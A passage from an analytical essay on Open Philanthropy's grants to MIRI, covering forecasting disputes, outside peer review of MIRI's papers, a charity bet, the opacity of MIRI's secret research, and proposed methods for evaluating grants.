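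MIRI's public campaigning since 2023 bears on both the skepticism and the optimism. The 2016 write-up considered MIRI almost entirely as a research institute and did not foresee its bestselling book, which several members of Congress said had influenced their thinking. Duncan Sabien, speaking for MIRI, said the book and its publicity were some evidence that the team can succeed at things it has never tried. That seems fair, though it is only one case.

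Readers will disagree about whether the effect was good. Someone who accepts the book's argument will probably think the book is the most useful thing MIRI has done. Someone who rejects it might still be glad to have the argument in a form that politicians and critics can examine. But a reader who thinks the danger is small and the benefits of AI are large could reasonably see the campaign as harmful, and more harmful the better it works. For that reader, only the "unforeseen" half of the 2016 prediction came true. When MIRI announced its new strategy, one critic who shared its concern predicted that the strategy would win little political influence but would put people off technical research.

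The prediction of harm is harder to check, because book sales are weak evidence of what AI researchers think, and they were the group Open Philanthropy was worried about. People who work on AI risk still disagree about whether MIRI did harm. Some say they regularly meet readers whom MIRI had put off the subject until they found a calmer writer. Some also blame MIRI's early talk of superintelligence for drawing investors and founders into building it, which would be an unforeseen harm, though one that mostly came before the grants. Others answer that most people find an AI catastrophe implausible without ever having heard of MIRI. Both sides rely mainly on personal impressions, so the prediction is about as unsettled as it was in 2016.

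### The December 2025 dispute

On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky made a more basic criticism of the foundation's judgment. He argued that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement around it had held mistaken views about when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin. He believed these views had controlled funding, and that the foundation had promoted them over views he considered saner. He asked people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong.

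Yudkowsky gave two examples. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when somebody could afford that much. Her median date was about 30 years away. Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI put the risk of catastrophe at about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Yudkowsky considers this a fallacy, because people tend to give each step too low a probability. (Six steps at 60% each come to about 5%.) He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that views like these would decide MIRI's chances of funding.

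Those who replied conceded part of the criticism. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed it was fair to say that around 2020 the foundation had a median timeline of about 30 years and put the chance of ruin at 10%. Karnofsky accepted that his own forecasts might have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the later change was. He conceded less about risk. In August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, he had written that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%.

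They disputed that the forecasts determined how the foundation spent its money. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought that most of the foundation's AI safety funding had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than the ones Yudkowsky described. Many staff believed they could do more good in those scenarios, whether or not those scenarios were the most likely. As evidence, Shlegeris pointed to a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky said that a chance above 10% of such AI by 2036 was important to how highly the foundation ranked the cause.

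Shah also thought the forecasts made little difference to technical grants. He remembered asking someone at the foundation for their view on a question while he worked at a research center it funded. They declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to fit their work to the funder's beliefs. Shah had no inside knowledge of whether the foundation had been unwilling to pay for public warnings, but he didn't recall many such projects being ready for funding in 2020.

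Karnofsky mainly argued that a person can predict badly and still decide well, as a stock trader can choose good trades without a detailed price forecast. Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent considerable time asking what the foundation should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, since many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy. MIRI's decision in 2023 that policy mattered more than its research gives this some support.

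Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He compared the foundation to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of serious flooding within the week while someone else is trying to get passengers into the lifeboats. Such an expert can make everyone else less alarmed even while preparing for the worst. He also argued that papers tend to do net harm when their funder thinks disaster is distant and unlikely but pays for them just in case. He attributed this partly to who gets funded and partly to researchers knowing what their funders want to hear. Shlegeris called this a poor model of the staff's attitudes.

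Some commenters questioned the premise. The forum user titotal pointed out that nobody can yet call the forecasts bad, since neither AGI nor ruin has happened. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom William MacAskill offered as a typical member of the movement's Oxford wing, reported that in 2017 eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute privately drew their forecasts for AGI. The middle of their median dates was 2034, which hardly fits the view Yudkowsky attributed to them.

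Yudkowsky's charge is a weak explanation of the MIRI grants, because the 2016 advisors thought Agent Foundations would be *less* useful if deep learning produced transformative AI soon. Shorter timelines would therefore have weakened the case for funding that research. A higher estimate of the risk might have strengthened the case, and both together might have favored paying MIRI to warn the public, but MIRI wasn't proposing that in 2016 or 2017. Cotra's report also came three years after the second grant. The charge could fit later decisions better.

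One commenter also suggested that the foundation had kept the 2016 grant small for the sake of appearances. The commenter had heard a rumor that staff wanted people to think Open Philanthropy didn't take MIRI seriously, because academics they interviewed had dismissed MIRI as cranks. The commenter thought the grant write-up supported this, since the foundation could have picked any amount between $500,000 and $1.5 million and had chosen $500,000 for signaling reasons.

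The rumor that Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 mainly to look dismissive of MIRI is half right. Open Philanthropy did say that it settled on the figure that would "most accurately signal our attitude", and it said again in 2017 that a larger grant might have suggested too strong an endorsement. But it had considered a range from $0 to $1.5 million a year, and it could have given nothing if it mainly wanted to look dismissive. It said that the amount was meant to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI without endorsing it enough to meet all its funding needs. Its main stated reason for refusing the larger sum was doubt about the research. The write-up can't rule out private motives, but it gives the rumor little support.

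## What does the case show about using outside reviewers to judge a grant?

### The argument over the 2016 review

In the autumn of 2016, Gregory Lewis and Nate Soares argued about the review on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lewis, who had complained about MIRI's lack of tangible results more than four years earlier, struggled to imagine a fairer hearing, or one more favorable to MIRI. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI, Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda, and the foundation had paid for outside experts. Lewis thought the best explanation for the verdict was that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or wasn't doing much good research. If even Dewey had failed to understand the work, Lewis wrote, MIRI looked more like "a mystical tradition than a research group".

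Soares replied that the papers were badly suited to the test. Before the review, he had told Beckstead that external reviewers had only an 8% chance of rating the delayed-feedback result "good" on its own, and a 20% chance for "Inductive Coherence". Neither result was hard to prove, and MIRI had finished the delayed-feedback proof in less than a week. Soares thought the impressive part was Garrabrant's discovery that the two methods conflicted, which led to logical induction. Reviewers can judge the difficulty of proving a theorem much more easily than the difficulty of finding the problem.

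Lewis thought MIRI had made a surprising mistake in sending such papers, since MIRI's technical quality was what people doubted. Soares answered that MIRI had put out only ten papers on its agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. One of the two he would have chosen to impress academics was about how players in a game can learn to predict one another. MIRI did send that paper, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet the foundation's other criteria.

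Soares's forecast was right, but someone who thought MIRI's work was weak would have made the same forecast, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the research was good. Open Philanthropy recorded that MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had far more time for discussion. If MIRI was right, the reviews were nearly useless as a measure of progress. Suppose strong research had an 8% chance of a good review and weak research had a 4% chance. A bad review would then be almost equally likely in both cases (92% and 96%), so it should hardly change anyone's mind. But if strong research had a 60% chance, a bad review would be 2.4 times as likely for weak research as for strong (96% against 40%). The real disagreement between Lewis and Soares was about how often good work gets a good review, and the forecast couldn't settle that. It does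 show that Soares didn't invent his explanation after seeing the results.

The reviewers were impressed by the HOL paper, also from MIRI, which is some evidence that they could recognize good work. Dewey argued in 2017 that if the problem had been social or one of communication, he would have expected the reviews to be less accurate and more broadly dismissive. A donor who knew mathematics PhD students at Oxford objected that the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student was "bemusingly unfair", because MIRI's main achievement was framing the problems. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the technical advisors, pointed out that the external reviewers had looked at the framing too. One had asked why the properties in "Inductive Coherence" were the right ones to study. The donor conceded the point but still gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt.

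Soares had a better case about Dewey's 100 hours. Dewey had asked which specific failures an AI system would show if its programmers didn't understand, for example, how to reason about unproved mathematics. Soares tried to answer such questions directly, although MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems that way. When Dewey wrote down his understanding midway through, Soares found that Dewey's concepts were very different from the ones Soares thought he had explained. Soares blamed himself for this. Dewey therefore couldn't examine MIRI's actual reasoning as closely as the number of hours suggests.

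Lewis's claim about fairness seems right if it's about effort and goodwill, but it's weaker as a claim about what the review could measure. He was also more worried about the quality of MIRI's work than its relevance, but the doubts about relevance have held up better.

### A $1,000 bet on the next evaluation

Lewis backed his view with a $1,000 bet at even odds against the researcher Carl Shulman on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would be more favorable to MIRI's research. The loser would pay a charity of the winner's choice. Shulman won in 2017 and chose MIRI. Lewis took the result as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had thought.

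The bet was about what Open Philanthropy would think, so Shulman would have won even if the foundation's new reviewer had been mistaken. It also didn't matter how much more favorable the new evaluation was, and Lewis lost even though Open Philanthropy was still skeptical on balance. Losing gave him reason to change his mind about MIRI only to the extent that the foundation had learned something about the research that he didn't know, and most of what it had learned was one person's opinion.

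Lewis had already named better things to bet on when he wrote in 2016 that MIRI needed to turn its unusual insights into good papers, the respect of other researchers, or work with industry. A bet on how many researchers outside MIRI would build on logical induction by 2020 would have taken longer to settle, but both men would have learned more about the research from it.

### Relying on one enthusiastic expert

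It can be reasonable to trust one expert over many when few people can judge the work. The HOL paper had only one external reviewer in 2016 because the foundation had particular difficulty finding anyone with the right background. If nine out of ten reviewers lack that background, the average opinion mostly reflects how the work looks to people who can't assess it. A funder looking for rare large successes may also do better funding research that a few good judges love than research that everybody mildly likes.

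The danger is that a funder can keep asking reviewers until one is enthusiastic. Suppose that strong research excites 30% of qualified reviewers and weak research excites 10%. If a funder asks one reviewer, an enthusiastic answer is three times as likely when the research is strong. But if the funder asks ten, the chance that exactly one is enthusiastic is about 39% for weak research and 12% for strong research, because strong research would excite about three of the ten on average. The same enthusiastic review can therefore count for or against the research, depending on how many other people the funder asked.

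Open Philanthropy had published most of the 2016 reviews, including less enthusiastic ones, and in 2017 it acknowledged how unusual the new reviewer's enthusiasm was. But it didn't say how many people it had asked about logical induction. The earlier external reviewers had read other papers, so it would be wrong to count them all as unimpressed by logical induction, MIRI's best result. The new reviewer's interest in AI safety probably made the reviewer more sympathetic than most machine learning researchers, but also better able to see what the work was for.

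A philosopher of science discussed the problem in early 2018 in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*. The philosopher was surprised that the foundation had explained a $500,000 grant at length and then a grant more than seven times as large (2.5 times as large per year) in a few sentences. When the philosopher asked about its criteria, the foundation replied that it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning and didn't have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's name.

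The expert's reasoning is a more important omission than the name, because anonymous review is normal in science. Without the reasoning, readers can't tell whether the expert thought logical induction would make AI safer or simply thought it was excellent mathematics. Even a very good review of the mathematics would not resolve the 2016 doubts about relevance. The philosopher suggested in the discussion that the foundation could have published the arguments with identifying details removed.

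The philosopher also wanted a panel of experts to replace the single reviewer. A defender of the foundation replied that a field this new had no established group of experts, and that organizations tend to set up panels when they want decisions they can defend. The philosopher answered with the example of Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that the continents drift. Wegener was far too confident, and his theory had serious problems, but other scientists could still have seen that it offered clear lines of research. On this view, a panel can agree that an idea is worth pursuing without agreeing that it's true. This seems right, and a panel would have been useful in 2017 even if Open Philanthropy had still sided with the enthusiast, because five reviews of logical induction would have given some idea of whether that person's opinion was common or unusual.

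### Judging research that nobody outside could read

Outside review became much harder after MIRI turned to secrecy in November 2018, as MIRI had expected. This affected people such as Larks, a writer who reviews AI safety organizations every year to help donors choose among them. In the 2018 review, Larks found that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year, with a few exceptions such as a series of posts about Agent Foundations.

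Larks found this very awkward. Secrecy might well be necessary, but an organization with dangerous discoveries looks the same from outside as one with no discoveries. Larks noted that a group might also not publish because it has produced nothing publishable, enjoys believing that it has exciting secrets, or is hiding something bad. Donors who accept "trust me" risk being cheated by charlatans, but refusing gives researchers an incentive to reveal dangerous ideas for money. After giving to MIRI for many years, Larks decided not to donate, mainly because of the lack of disclosure but also because MIRI already had a large budget and large reserves.

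Open Philanthropy increased its support over the same period:

| Awarded | General support | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | Review of five papers and results, plus MIRI's other contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | One very positive review, and less concern about signaling too much endorsement |
| February 2019 (increased that November) | $2,652,500 | Average of a committee's votes |
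| April 2020 | $7,703,750 | Average of a committee's votes |

The four grants total about $14.6 million, and the foundation awarded about 71% of that in 2019 and 2020. MIRI announced the last of them as its largest grant to date. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, it covered roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. It came four months after Soares publicly reported slower progress than he expected, and about eight months before MIRI said the project had largely failed.

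Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains how the foundation set the last two amounts. Staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organizations read materials the grantees had submitted, discussed them, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. The foundation then averaged the votes. One aim was to make the decisions less dependent on any one person's quirks. But averaging produces a figure even when the members disagree completely. If half of them vote to give an organization nothing and the other half vote for $8 million, it gets $4 million, an amount that nobody voted for and no single argument supports.

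Open Philanthropy's public explanations for these grants are very short. In 2019 it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier write-ups, and it used the same words in 2020. Those earlier write-ups were about public work, most of it from before the 2017 program. Readers couldn't learn from them whether that program, which now took much of MIRI's spending, was going well. Committee members may have known more than the foundation published, but neither the 2019 nor the 2020 write-up mentions anyone reading the unpublished research.

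Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published the deeper reassessment it had planned for 2018. In April 2024 the 2016 write-up still included a promise of further details about the original evaluation, though Dewey's post had supplied some of them. The enthusiastic review may have persuaded the foundation that it already had the stronger case for MIRI's research it had wanted before renewing. If so, this one review had a lot of influence, since the foundation kept citing the same pros and cons while its support grew.

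Other donors may have inferred too much from these grants. Open Philanthropy believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated the organizations it funded, and admitted that it provided less oversight than it ideally wanted to. Its opinion of MIRI seems to have mattered to these donors. In October 2016, with four days left in its fundraiser, MIRI had received about $384,000, perhaps 35–60% of what Soares would have expected from past years. He wondered whether donors were leaving MIRI's funding to Open Philanthropy, or had taken something it did as a signal to give less. Lewis suspected that the critical review itself had put some donors off, but neither he nor Soares could show which explanation was right.

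Larks's 2020 review shows how little a careful outsider could find out about MIRI. Larks noted again that MIRI was very difficult to evaluate because of its secrecy, and picked out three recent forum posts by its staff as insightful. MIRI announced its change of direction just after the review came out, and Larks added a note linking to the news.

### What other methods would have changed

MIRI preferred longer exchanges between reviewers and researchers. If the academics had talked with Garrabrant for a day, they would probably have understood why he cared about two easy theorems, and might have thought better of MIRI's progress. Soares's experience with Dewey suggests that having reviewers explain the work back to the researchers early on would be an easy improvement. But talking longer probably wouldn't have removed the doubts about relevance. By July 2017 Dewey understood MIRI well enough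 that Soares called his account of the reasons for its research "a decent summary", and Dewey still gave the research only a 10% chance of helping significantly. Long exchanges also take up researchers' time, and reviewers may come to share a group's assumptions by spending so much time with it.

Larks suggested that major donors could read MIRI's secret research and vouch for it to smaller donors if they thought it was worth supporting. This would have mattered most for the 2019 and 2020 grants. Open Philanthropy could have said in one sentence that a qualified person had read the work, and what that person thought of it, without revealing any results. But the reader might not have foreseen that the research would fail. Soares knew the program as well as anyone, and in December 2019 he still expected exciting results reasonably soon. An outsider with less invested in it might have been more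 doubtful, but Open Philanthropy would first have had to find one who could follow the work, a problem it had faced since 2016.

The philosopher of science proposed that funders set milestones in advance and extend a grant only if the researchers meet them. If the 2020 grant had required such a decision after the first year, about $3.9 million would have come up for review in the spring of 2021, after MIRI had announced that it was changing direction. Open Philanthropy might still have paid, since the money was for MIRI as a whole, but it would have had to decide knowing about the failure. A member of MIRI's board had argued against this kind of pressure in 2016. She thought that evaluations are unreliable in a field without agreed methods, and that researchers who don't have to please an evaluator will typically waste more time but are more likely to produce something exceptional. This is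 a reasonable argument for long grants, but it is weaker when nobody outside can see the research, because the funder then can't tell the exceptional case from the typical one.

**Recorded forecasts.** MIRI already makes forecasts about its own projects. In the discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, someone speaking for MIRI called its estimates of whether projects would work out "actually pretty calibrated", and added that smaller and clearer projects succeed more often than larger or vaguer ones. Donors would need to see the forecasts to check this. A published estimate would have been especially useful for the 2017 program, which was both large and vague. In October 2017, Soares and Dewey could each have written down the chance that MIRI's leaders would still be focusing mainly on the program at the end of 2020. MIRI could have settled that question without disclosing any research. If Soares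 had said 30%, donors would have known they were funding a risky experiment, but if he had said 90%, the program's failure would have given them a good reason to discount his confidence in whatever MIRI tried next.
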